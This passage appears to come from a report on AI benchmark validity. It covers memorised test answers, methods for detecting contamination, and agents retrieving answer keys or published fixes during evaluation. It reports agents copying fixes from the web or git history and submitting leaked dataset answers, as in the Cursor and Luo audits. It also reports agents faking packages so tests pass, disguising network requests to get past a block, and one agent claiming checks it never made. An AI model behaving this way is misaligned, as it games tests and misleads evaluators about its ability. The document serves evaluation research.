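
These companies are not a random sample. Nate attracted an investigation after raising tens of millions of dollars, and Presto's shares traded publicly, so investors and regulators had reason to examine both companies' claims. A small private company that hid ten workers and never ran short of money might never attract a journalist's attention. Just Walk Out became famous because a very large company withdrew it from its stores, a year after the original report.

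The number of known cases depends on how many companies conceal human operators and how likely each is to get caught. If five companies out of 1,000 were exposed, that would mean 0.5% conceal operators if all that do so get caught, but 50%, or 500 companies, if only one in 100 does. Nobody knows the chance of exposure, and it surely differs between listed and private companies.

Counting prosecutions for exaggerated AI claims, often called "AI washing", would not show how common hidden human workers are. Quinn Emanuel lists several such cases with no concealed operators. Two investment advisers claimed to use AI that they allegedly did not have, and the head of an advertising company fabricated test results. In April 2026 prosecutors charged officers of a company that claimed to offer AI-driven business automation, but the allegations concern its finances. Adding these cases to Nate and Presto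 would inflate the count of companies with hidden workers and still miss every company whose hidden workers have not been discovered.

To estimate how common hidden human workers are, an auditor would have to choose AI products at random and use logs and staff records to inspect how each one handles its orders. The auditor would also have to decide beforehand whether a person who checks one receipt in 50 counts as a hidden worker, and whether a sentence in a filing that customers never read counts as disclosure.

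## Tests for answers memorised in training

Even an agent that does all its own work can get credit for the wrong ability if its model learned the answers in training. *Training contamination* means that test questions or answers were in the model's training data. Tests built from public code are especially vulnerable. Every issue in SWE-bench has a public fix, and half the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, as Brand and Denain noted in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), so most of the fixes have been on the web for years.

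Swapping the scaffold or removing a tool can show that a score depends on the model, but not whether the model works out the answer or remembers it. Tests for memorised answers try to separate the two, since a remembered fix is of little use on a new bug.

### How recall can look like debugging

A model that remembers the answer to a quiz question simply gives it, but a programming agent that remembers a bug still has to open files, edit code and run tests. Its transcript can therefore look much the same whether it found the bug or remembered it.

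Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, compared two runs on one bug in Django, the web framework that supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified. In the ordinary repository, the agent searched for the relevant method in the right folder, opened the faulty file and finished in 37 actions. When the researchers renamed the files, classes and functions, the agent took 217 actions to reach the same fix. Familiarity with Django had probably guided the shorter run, but nobody could have told that from its transcript alone, since the issue named the method and a good programmer might have taken the same steps.

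A model's written reasoning occasionally reveals what it remembers. In another Django task, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) quotes GPT-5.2's reasoning that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Fable 5's notes on Pokémon FireRed also revealed what it remembered. But a model can use what it remembers without writing it down, so evaluators need other tests.

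### Searching for copied text

The most direct test is to search the training data for the benchmark. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites such a search of the training data for StarCoder, an open model. Software looked for duplicates and experts checked them. They found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the data.

Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models for test material, because the companies keep the data secret. Singh (2026) points out in *LeakScale* that a search can also miss paraphrases and translations. It can raise false alarms too, because a reading test built on Wikipedia passages will overlap with any training set that includes Wikipedia, even if the questions and answers are absent.

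Another version of the test compares the agent's output with the original solution, so it doesn't require access to the training data. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asked models to build whole programs from a specification, then measured the share of 12-token sequences in their code that also appeared in the public original. For Claude Fable 5, the overlap exceeded 75% on 13 of 186 tasks, with a maximum of 98%. Claude Sonnet 5 exceeded 75% on only one task. Two programmers working independently would rarely write whole programs that similar, so Fable 5 had almost certainly learned some of this code in training, unless it could download the original during the test.

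Low overlap with the original patches is much weaker evidence than high overlap. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that agents' successful patches were not close copies of the originals, but noted that this doesn't rule out memorisation. An agent that remembers which file to change and why can still write the change in its own way.

### Measuring how familiar the text is

*Membership tests* check for signs that a text was in a model's training data. A language model gives a probability to each token that might come next, and these probabilities tend to be higher for the tokens in text it was trained on. One such test, Min-K%, uses only the tokens in the text with the lowest probabilities, because unseen text usually contains a few tokens with very low probabilities. The evaluator needs these probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

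How well a model predicts a single question is weak evidence of memorisation, since a model also predicts easy text well. *Dataset inference* therefore compares the model's predictions on the whole benchmark with its predictions on similar questions it can't have seen, and tests whether the difference is too large to be chance. When no such questions exist, a version called *post-hoc dataset inference* uses another model to write them. Another method, CoDeC, shows the model an example from the benchmark before each question. The example should help the model predict unfamiliar material, but may have no effect or make its predictions worse if it has already memorised the benchmark.

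Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested these three methods on 25 models, most of them with known training data. Only 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct. Dataset inference got 28 of 32 verdicts right in the most controlled setting. But it also flagged three versions of the model OLMo 2 as trained on parts of the MMLU and DROP benchmarks that were not in their training data. The comparison questions came from another part of each benchmark, and the method had probably detected some difference between the parts.

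Post-hoc dataset inference needs far more text than a benchmark contains. With 2,000 documents per set, its artificial comparison texts were easy to tell from real ones, and it was right in 12 of 32 cases. It was right in 23 cases when the generator was trained on nearly all the available data. CoDeC gave similar scores to the parts of a dataset that a model had trained on and the parts it hadn't. CoDeC may help find which of many models looks unusual, but it can't establish that a particular test wasn't in a model's training data.

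Reasoning models are harder still to check, because later training can hide the evidence of contamination while leaving much of the benefit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately trained a small model on questions from six benchmarks, with worked solutions. This raised its average score to 47.2%, compared with 38.4% after similar training without those questions. Several tests could detect the contamination at first. The researchers then gave both versions reinforcement learning (training by reward) on other questions. Detection generally became less accurate, but the contaminated version still scored 45.6%, against 40.5% for the clean one.

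#### How much contamination a test could miss

A test that finds nothing may simply be too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest contaminated fraction of a benchmark that a test has an 80% chance of detecting, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

α ≈ 2.49 / (e√m).

Here m is the number of questions, and e measures how well the test separates seen questions from unseen ones. It is the difference between their average test scores, divided by the standard deviation for unseen questions. For the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and a test with e = 0.5, α is about 22%, so this test would probably miss it if the model had seen 50 of the tasks. Halving α would take four times as many questions, which the benchmark doesn't have. Shihab and colleagues found that the formula can be unreliable for small samples, so these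 figures are rough.

Benchmark authors can make contamination easier to detect if they prepare before release. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes rewording the questions with a language model that leaves a statistical pattern in its choice of words. A model that trains on these questions picks up traces of the pattern, which a test can detect. In small trial models, the test clearly detected contamination that had raised a score by 5 points. The method can't help with benchmarks that are already public in their original wording.

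### The question-order test

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a way to limit false alarms without a set of unseen questions. If a benchmark's questions are in random order, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer that order to any other. The test works as follows:

1. Divide the file into, say, 50 blocks of consecutive questions.
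2. Calculate the probability that the model gives to each block in its published order.
3. Shuffle the questions within the block many times and calculate the average (log) probability.
4. Check whether the published order comes out ahead across the blocks by more than chance would explain.

To find out how sensitive the test is, Oren and colleagues put ten benchmark files into the training data of a new model. The test easily detected all seven files that appeared 10 or more times, but none of the three that appeared once. In a second experiment, the test detected files reliably once they appeared about four times.

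When run on several public models, the test showed little evidence of contamination. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, no result was close to significant. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks and got positive results for every model except the base version of Gemma.

The order test suits a quiz that circulates as one file. It is a poor fit for SWE-bench, because a model can learn every fix from the projects' own pages without seeing the benchmark's list of tasks. The test can also mislead when a file's order isn't random, as with numbered questions, because a model may prefer that order without having seen the file.

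### New questions and disguised ones

An evaluator can also write a new benchmark that closely matches the original and compare a model's scores on the two. The best-known example is GSM1k, a set of grade-school maths problems that Hugh Zhang and colleagues published in 2024 and wrote to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time mostly did about as well on both sets. Both are now too easy to tell frontier models apart, but the method is still useful.

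A twin, a set of new questions that matches the original test, directly measures how much memorisation affects the score, and it works on any model that answers questions. But the new questions must be as hard as the originals, and there must be enough of them. If a model gets about 80% on two sets of 1,000 questions, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 3 points.

Chen and colleagues disguised the existing SWE-bench tasks, because writing an equivalent benchmark would have meant inventing whole software projects. They reworded the issues, renamed the projects' files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. These changes lowered the pass rate by 6.0 points for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 8.4 for GPT-5.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's pass rate fell by 14.4 points, but this figure covers only 300 tasks that the researchers had picked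 for the strongest signs of memorisation. Renaming caused most of the drop, and rewording the issues made almost no difference.

Renaming might also make code harder to understand. When QuerySet becomes LedgerSuite, the name no longer tells a newcomer what the class does. To check for this effect, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release, and it solved 17.3% with or without the disguise. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the sample is small. The disguise reduced the model's successes on the old tasks by about a quarter. The same reduction on the new tasks would be only four or five tasks, and chance could hide a loss that small.

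The number of actions is stronger evidence. It rose by 76% on the old tasks but only 8% on the new ones, whereas confusing names should have slowed the agent on both. The disguise seems to remove an advantage the model had on SWE-bench Verified. But part of that advantage may be general knowledge of Django, which an experienced web developer would also have.

### Tasks from before and after the training cutoff

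A model's *training cutoff* is the date at which its training data ends. If the model scores much lower on tasks created after that date, it may have memorised answers to the older ones. Prathifkumar and colleagues cite a study by Reem Aleithan and colleagues, which found that 94% of SWE-bench's issues were older than the cutoffs of the most common models. Agents solved a much smaller share of newer issues.

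Newer tasks may also be harder or easier than older ones. Brand and Denain mention a benchmark on which a model did better on tasks from after its training cutoff, though the sample was small. Tasks that are new to one model may also be in the next model's training data, because that model will have a later cutoff.

A repository's popularity is a poor substitute for the dates of its tasks when testing for memorised answers. *The Recall Trap* (2026), a study of code retrieval on SWE-bench Verified, checked whether its main effect was larger in repositories with more GitHub stars and found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.12). But every repository in the benchmark is popular, so models could have memorised tasks from all of them. The paper calls tasks from after the training cutoff the decisive control.

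### Finding the right file without seeing the code

An evaluator can also remove information that a model should need and see whether it answers anyway. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) notes that the makers of SWE-QA-Pro, a set of questions about code, dropped the ones that models could answer without tools.

Prathifkumar and colleagues used this approach to test whether models had memorised SWE-bench Verified. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which files would have to change to fix an issue. In one version the model saw only the text of the issue. In the other it also saw a list of the repository's files, but none of the code.

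The researchers used all 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 500 from BeetleBox, another collection of real bugs. The BeetleBox issues came from five well-known Python projects, including Ansible and Apache Airflow, and one of the researchers replaced any that were too vague. They added 109 issues from January 2025 and 50 from September 2025, both from SWE-rebench, which regularly collects new tasks. They give November 2024 as the training cutoff for both models, so neither should have seen the SWE-rebench issues.

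These are the percentages of issues for which each model named the right files, with Claude 3.5 before the slash and Claude 3.7 after it:

| Benchmark | Issue only: every file | Issue only: at least one | With file list: every file | With file list: at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0 / 63.2 | 72.8 / 71.0 | 76.0 / 73.0 | 83.6 / 82.4 |
| BeetleBox | 12.2 / 12.0 | 43.0 / 44.6 | 21.0 / 17.6 | 68.6 / 59.8 |
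| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4 / 19.3 | 34.9 / 38.5 | 43.1 / 44.0 | 87.2 / 81.7 |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0 / 8.0 | 34.0 / 30.0 | 28.0 / 22.0 | 74.0 / 70.0 |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise that the models were up to six times better on SWE-bench Verified, and conclude that its tasks were probably in the training data. Their own table contradicts their claim that the results on SWE-bench Verified were always significantly better. Given the file list, Claude 3.5 named at least one correct file for 87.2% of the January issues and 83.6% of those in SWE-bench Verified. Contrary to what they suggest, the task can evidently be done without memory, because file names and issue texts contain useful clues.

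The sixfold difference is also misleading because it counts only answers that name every file in the fix. Given only the issue, Claude 3.5 found some but not all of the files for about 31% of BeetleBox issues and 8% of SWE-bench Verified issues. This can happen only when a fix spans several files, so naming every file was probably much harder on BeetleBox.

The fairest comparison is therefore how often a model finds at least one correct file from the issue alone. On this measure, Claude 3.5 scored 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified, 43.0% on BeetleBox and 34 to 35% on SWE-rebench. If anything, the measure favours BeetleBox and SWE-rebench, since a fix that spans several files gives the model more correct files to find, so the gap of roughly 30 points or more still needs an explanation.

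#### Are the repositories merely famous?

One possible explanation is that the models know Django and the other repositories well, without remembering any particular issue. They might know where Django keeps its login code, as an experienced Django developer would. The BeetleBox projects are also well known, but perhaps less so.

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, had already tested this more directly. They asked ten models to name one file to change, given only the issue and the repository's name. Besides SWE-bench Verified, they used other tasks from the full SWE-bench, more recent issues from the same repositories, and issues from seven other famous projects, such as NumPy and PyTorch. Averaging the ten models' published scores gives:

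| Source of the issues | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67% |
| Other tasks from the full SWE-bench | 64% |
| Recent issues, same repositories | 50% |
| Other famous repositories | 50% |

The models did equally well on recent issues from these repositories and on issues from other famous projects. If they simply knew these repositories unusually well, they should have done better on the recent issues too. They scored the extra 17 points only on the old issues, which suggests that they remembered something about those issues or their fixes. Liang and colleagues also conclude that models are biased towards the SWE-bench repositories in general, but these averages don't support that.

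Clearer issue descriptions can't explain much of the gap either. Human reviewers chose the issues in SWE-bench Verified partly for clarity, yet the models did almost as well on the rest of SWE-bench. About a quarter of the issues in each of these four sets mention the correct file path, and the gap remains when those issues are excluded. Older bugs may still tend to be in more obvious places, which could contribute to the gap. A model that has memorised which file to change also may not have memorised the fix.

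To test whether models had memorised the fixes, Liang and colleagues showed them the code just before each change and asked them to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Some changes are only a line or two, which a good programmer might guess. The researchers did not run this test on new issues, so nobody knows how often guessing would succeed.

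### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Its reasons were that models had memorised some of the tasks, which raises scores, and that many of the tests were faulty, which lowers them.

To look for memorisation, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the original fix and vary its approach, and another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced details that they could hardly have guessed. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected line of code from little more than a task's ID.

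This is conclusive evidence that the models had learned some of the tasks. But OpenAI did not publish how many, so its examples can't support its broader claim that improvements increasingly reflect exposure in training. Chen and colleagues estimated the share with a similar test, in which people revealed each issue to a model piece by piece. They found signs of memory in more than 65% of tasks for every model. The share of tasks where a model recalled the actual code change or the tests was much smaller, a little over 18% for the lowest-scoring model. The larger figure includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which general knowledge of the project might explain.

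Faulty tests are a separate problem from memorisation. OpenAI asked engineers to examine 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In 26, the tests checked for features that the issue hadn't asked for, and the other 7 had various faults.

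The 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately picked problems that a strong model often failed. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be faulty, which is still higher than the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated.

Faulty tests can also make memorisation more valuable, because an agent that remembers the original fix already knows the function name that the tests require. An agent that failed all 82 of those problems could score at most 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. Recall probably helped with some of these, though the model may also have guessed a name, or the reviewers may have been too strict.

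OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases of recall. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 because it considered almost 30% of the benchmark's tests broken, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. A benchmark can therefore be less contaminated and still measure ability poorly.

### What the results say about the model's share

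A positive result on a detection test shows that the model probably saw the material, but not how many points this added to its score. Singh measured the gain using newly written coding tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on an arbitrary fact nobody could work out. Singh trained two copies of each model, giving each copy the facts for half the tasks, and compared their scores on the same tasks.

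Training on the facts raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, and the gain persisted when Singh reworded the tasks. On database queries, Gemma 4 31B gained more than three times as much as Mistral 7B, but on Python tasks Mistral gained more. The size of these gains depends on Singh's training settings, so it doesn't predict the effect on a real benchmark. But the differences between models and tasks show that deducting a standard number of points wouldn't correct every contaminated model's score.

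Even proof that a model has memorised particular fixes gives only a range for what the agent would score without them. Suppose an agent solves 400 of 500 tasks, and its model can reproduce the fix for 100 of those 400 from memory. Without the memorised fixes, the agent might have solved all of those 100 tasks or none of them, so its score would be anywhere from 60% to 80%, or lower if the test missed other memorised fixes. A matched set of new tasks can narrow the range, because it shows how often the agent succeeds when its model hasn't memorised the fixes.

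Remembered answers count towards the model's share of the score on that benchmark, since the scaffold did not supply them. But they can make the scaffold look less useful than it is. In Chen and colleagues' disguised repositories, more than 80% of the agents' extra actions went into exploring the code. An agent that already knows where the bug is gains little from a better search tool, so an experiment on familiar tasks may understate what the tool would add on a company's private code.

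The strength of a negative result depends on the test. If the order test finds nothing, the model probably did not train on many exact copies of the benchmark file, but it may have trained on every answer from other sources. A membership test can at best rule out contamination above a certain fraction, and only if the evaluator has shown that the test works on that kind of model.

Equal scores on old tasks and equally hard new ones are better evidence, because they limit how much recall could have raised the old-task score. That limit may be loose, since with 110 tasks and a pass rate of 17%, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. Even if the model memorised none of the answers, the agent could have found them on the web or in the repository's history instead of working them out.

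## Answers found while the agent is working

*Run-time leakage* happens when an agent can reach test answers while it is working, for example by web search or in a repository's history. Its effect is usually easier to measure than that of memorised answers, because an evaluator can block a website, run the same agent again and see how far the score falls, but can't remove a memory from a model.

An agent that copies a published bug fix has shown that it can find and apply the fix, but the programmer who wrote it did the debugging.

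### Search agents that find the answer key

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts in over a hundred fields. Its makers restrict access to the file on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, but other users have posted open copies there. Some of these users also removed the marker text that helps developers keep the questions out of training data.

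In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three of Perplexity's search agents on the exam and logged the pages they retrieved. For about 3% of the questions, an agent retrieved what looked like a copy of the dataset. In one case the agent compared its own answer with the one in the dataset and submitted the dataset's.

The agents did better on these questions than on the others, but these questions might have been easier. To check, the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the copies added only about half a point to the score on the whole exam (0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5), which can still change the order of two agents near the top of a leaderboard.

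The 3% figure is rough because the detector looked for web addresses that contained "huggingface" and the letters "hle". It would have counted an unrelated page by a user named Ashley, and it missed copies on any other site. The figure also applies only to Perplexity's agents in the spring of 2025. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's previews.

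To find out where the agents' gains from searching came from, Han and colleagues compared five conditions:

- *Default*: the agent searches freely. This is the baseline for the other conditions.
- *No search*: the agent can't use any website. The difference from the default is everything that searching adds, legitimate or not.
- *Host blocked*: the agent can use any site except Hugging Face. The difference from the default is what that one site adds.
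- *Host only*: the agent can use only Hugging Face. The difference from no search is a rough upper limit on what the site could add, since the agent has nowhere else to look.
- *Date cutoff*: the agent sees only pages from before the benchmark's release. The difference from the default is what later pages add, including copies and discussions of the questions.

On Humanity's Last Exam, searching roughly tripled the accuracy of Perplexity's strongest agent, and blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of that gain. When search was limited to pages dated before the benchmark, scores were lower than with the default search but still far higher than with no search. Much of the gain therefore came from pages that can't be copies of the benchmark. Some of those pages may still contain answers, because the question writers could have used them as sources. The filter also relies on the date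 recorded for each page, so it may have let in some later pages.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied medical exam questions, which revision websites and forums copy widely. They distinguished search results that only point to a benchmark, pages that contain the question but not the answer, and pages that contain both. Only the last kind consistently helped. On the MedMCQA benchmark, the agent Tongyi Deep Research found pages containing the answers to about 24% of the questions. Its provisional answer was correct 19% of the time just before it found such a page and 79% one step later.

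Even so, leaving out those questions lowers the agent's score only from about 87% to 85%, as calculated from the published counts. This estimate assumes the leaked questions were about as hard as the rest.

The gap between how often the agent found answers and how much search raised its score was even larger for Google's Gemini Deep Research. On 100 questions from MedQA, another medical benchmark, it visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

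### Fixes left in the repository

In SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, the agent's copy of a project usually includes its history, which records every change. If the benchmark's makers restore the files from before the fix but leave later changes in the history, the fix will still be there. An agent that reads the history to understand the code may find the solution, and one with web access may find it on the project's public page.

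Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, measured the first of these leaks on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. They ran 13 models with the original histories and with trimmed ones, and turned off internet access in both cases. Trimming lowered the score by 6.9 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.3 for GPT-5.4. The other ten models' scores changed by about a point or less, which could be chance.

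A separate test of open-weight models showed a larger change. Qwen3-Coder Next scored 57.8% with the original histories, higher than all but two of the 13 models. With trimmed histories it scored 43.4%, lower than any of them. Its developer had published a score of 44.3%, so the lower figure is probably the fair one.

Gupta and colleagues also told four Qwen models to read a file's history before editing it. This is reasonable advice for a programmer, and it raised Qwen3.6 27B's score from 51.4% to 66.8%. With a trimmed history and without the advice, the model scored 49.7%. Most of the 15-point gain probably came from leading the model to the answers, but someone who compared only the two prompts would have credited all of it to the better prompt.

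Trimming usually lowers scores in other tests too. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) describes 300 tasks in several programming languages. The existing software had trimmed the history of Python projects but not of projects in other languages. After a full clean-up, none of eight models scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests programming for games, four agents with web access retrieved a project's original source code, and all four scored higher than they did without access.

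*SWE-Master* (2026) reports an exception, a model whose score fell slightly when its developers let it read the history. They had blocked this access throughout training and suggest that the model never learned to exploit it, though such a small drop could also be due to chance.

### Cursor's audit of Claude Opus 4.8

The best-known study of run-time leakage comes from Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent. Its researchers had another AI agent read the transcripts of 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. This auditor saw the task and everything Claude did, but not whether the run passed. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the auditor judged that Claude had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of the successful runs.

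In 57% of all runs, Opus found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's history. These percentages can't be compared directly with the 63%, because they include runs that failed.

Agents sometimes find clues that a solution exists. In a task from a related benchmark, an agent tried to reproduce a bug reported in 2019, but the test computer had a newer version of the program without the bug. The agent inferred that somebody had already fixed it and went looking for the fix.

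Cursor then removed the projects' histories and blocked the web, except for sites that supply software packages. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. That is a much smaller drop than the 63% might suggest, and the two figures can be combined:

- Successful runs with retrieval: 0.63 × 87.1 ≈ 55 points.
- Points lost when retrieval was blocked: 87.1 − 73.0 ≈ 14.
- Share of the retrieved fixes that Opus apparently didn't need: (55 − 14) / 55 ≈ 0.74.

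So Opus could probably have solved about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. It may have looked it up only because that was quicker.

This calculation assumes that all the lost points came from tasks where Opus had retrieved the fix. If the block also removed legitimate help, such as documentation, some of the losses came from other tasks, and the true share is higher than three quarters. The calculation also assumes that the block stopped every leak. But a package site may carry a later release that includes the fix, and Opus may have memorised some fixes. If Opus used either source, it solved fewer tasks by its own reasoning than the calculation suggests.

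Mistakes by the auditor matter less. If a tenth of the runs it flagged were innocent, the share would be 71% instead of 74%.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a rival model, Composer 2.5, and uses the study to argue for private benchmarks such as its own. But Composer's score fell the most in the study, by 20.7 points from 74.7% to 54.0%, and Cursor no longer treats the model's standard score on the benchmark as reliable. This makes it less likely that Cursor designed the study to embarrass a competitor.

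The leaks also exaggerated progress between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has bugs from projects in several programming languages, Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 under the standard conditions and 6.0 points higher under the strict ones. Composer fell from ninth of 18 model settings under the standard conditions to last under the strict ones.

The size of the gap can vary for the same model. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on SWE-bench Pro in Cursor's test, which blocked both the history and the web, but lost 6.9 points when Gupta and colleagues trimmed only the history. The two groups used different scaffolds and prompts, and Jain notes that Cursor's agents tried to retrieve fixes more often when the prompt told them to work without stopping.

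### Repaired versions of SWE-bench Pro

Two groups released repaired versions of SWE-bench Pro in the autumn of 2026. For SWE-Bench Pro Verified, Pujun Zheng and colleagues blocked websites that host code, hid files related to the tests and revised 102 tasks. Dan and colleagues report that with the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes.

The second number helps to rule out chance. An agent rarely solves exactly the same tasks in two runs, but if the leaks had made no difference, it should have gained about as many tasks as it lost. The net loss of 171 tasks would be 23 percentage points if the model attempted all 731.

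The other version is SWE-Bench Pro V2, which Dan and colleagues built themselves. While preparing it, they found that a frontier model had copied solutions word for word from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, or 68%. This share is close to the estimate of three quarters for Opus 4.8, and it is measured more directly than the share implied by Cursor's figures because it follows the same tasks before and after the block. The true share may be a little higher, since some of the 114 lost tasks would probably have failed on any second attempt.

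In V2, the agent can connect only to its own model while it works, and the projects' histories no longer contain the fixes. The evaluators then apply the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the project and run the tests there. This last step proved necessary because some agents made fake versions of software packages that the closed network kept them from downloading. Those runs passed in the agent's own workspace but failed in the fresh copy. In one run, Gemini disguised a request for a package as traffic to its own model, but the network blocked it.

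V2 scores are higher than those on the original benchmark, despite the stricter rules. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the V2 tasks, compared with 79.5% of the original ones in Gupta and colleagues' scaffold. This is probably mainly because Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks, many of which had rejected correct solutions. The difference in scores therefore can't show how much the leaks raised scores on the original benchmark. To measure the leaks' effect, an evaluator would have to run the repaired tasks with and without them.

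With the network open, Opus 5 contacted sites that host code in only 32 of its 642 runs on V2 (5%). In Cursor's test, Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 57% of runs. The newer model may be less inclined to look for answers, but the task descriptions, scaffold and prompts also differed.

### Unearned passes in newer models

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (September 2026), Luo, Luu and colleagues examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They call a pass *unearned* if the agent did not show the ability the task was meant to test. An unearned pass counts as a *violation* only if the transcript shows how the agent got around the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected the grade or was meant to. Other unearned passes usually point to weak tests. For example, one agent passed after claiming to have verified facts that weren't in the page it had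 read.

These are the violation rates on SWE-bench Pro, for tasks that each model passed:

| Model | Tasks passed | Tasks with a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% |

The rise and fall are both too large to be chance, but their cause is unclear. The researchers used existing runs and did not check that every model had the same access to the web and the projects' histories. A model that couldn't reach the fix would have a rate near zero, even if it would have copied the fix given access. The researchers therefore don't attribute the newest models' improvement to better alignment.

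Selection also affects these rates, because a model that stops copying may fail the task, and the table leaves out failed tasks. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67%, so selection explains only a small part of the fall to 11%.

The same counts give a rough idea of how often the copying was necessary. Fable 5.1 passed 24 of the 36 tasks on which Fable 5 had a violation, and at most four of these passes involved violations of its own. GPT-6 Astra passed at least 63 of the 71 tasks on which GPT-5.6-Sol had one, with no violations. Most of these tasks can therefore be solved honestly, but the later models may be more capable, so the earlier ones might not have managed without copying.

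Violations were much rarer on the other four benchmarks, where no model had a rate above 13%. SWE-bench Pro is unusually vulnerable to them because the fixes for its tasks are public.

### Audits and blocking

An audit of transcripts shows what the agent did, while a blocking experiment shows what it needed. Several studies have done both, at least roughly:

| Source and agent | Solved tasks where the agent reached the fix, as % of all tasks | Points lost after blocking |
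|---|---|---|
| Jain: Claude Opus 4.8, history and web | 55 | 14.1 |
| Dan and colleagues: a frontier model, web | 48 | 15.6 |
| Gupta and colleagues: Qwen3-Coder Next, history | 18.1 | 14.4 |
| Gupta and colleagues: GPT-5.4, history | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Gupta and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.6, history | 4.7 | 6.9 |

The second row counts only losses among the tasks with copied solutions, as a share of the original 731.

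In most rows, the audit figure is larger than the loss, because the agent could have solved some of the tasks anyway, but for Opus 4.6 the audit figure is smaller. Gupta and colleagues counted a run only if the agent had opened the exact change that fixed the bug. This rule is unlikely to count a run by mistake, but it misses many indirect clues, such as a related change or a later comment describing the fix, that could help just as much.

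A blocking experiment includes the effects of clues that an auditor would miss, but it can't distinguish them from chance or from the loss of legitimate help. It also usually gives one number for the whole benchmark, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a particular pass was honest has to read the transcript. Blocking the leaks and rerunning the agent gives a better estimate of its score without leaked answers than deducting the flagged passes does. Deducting every flagged pass from Opus 4.8's score would leave 32%, but it scored 73% with the leaks blocked.

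#### How reliable are the auditors?

Few of the automated auditors have published error rates. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify whether a retrieved page revealed the answer, then compared its classifications with human labels. On one benchmark, the model detected 83.3% of the leaks with no false positives, but there were only about a dozen leaks. On MedQA, 94.85% of the leaks it flagged were real, but people checked only the flagged cases, so the number it missed is unknown.

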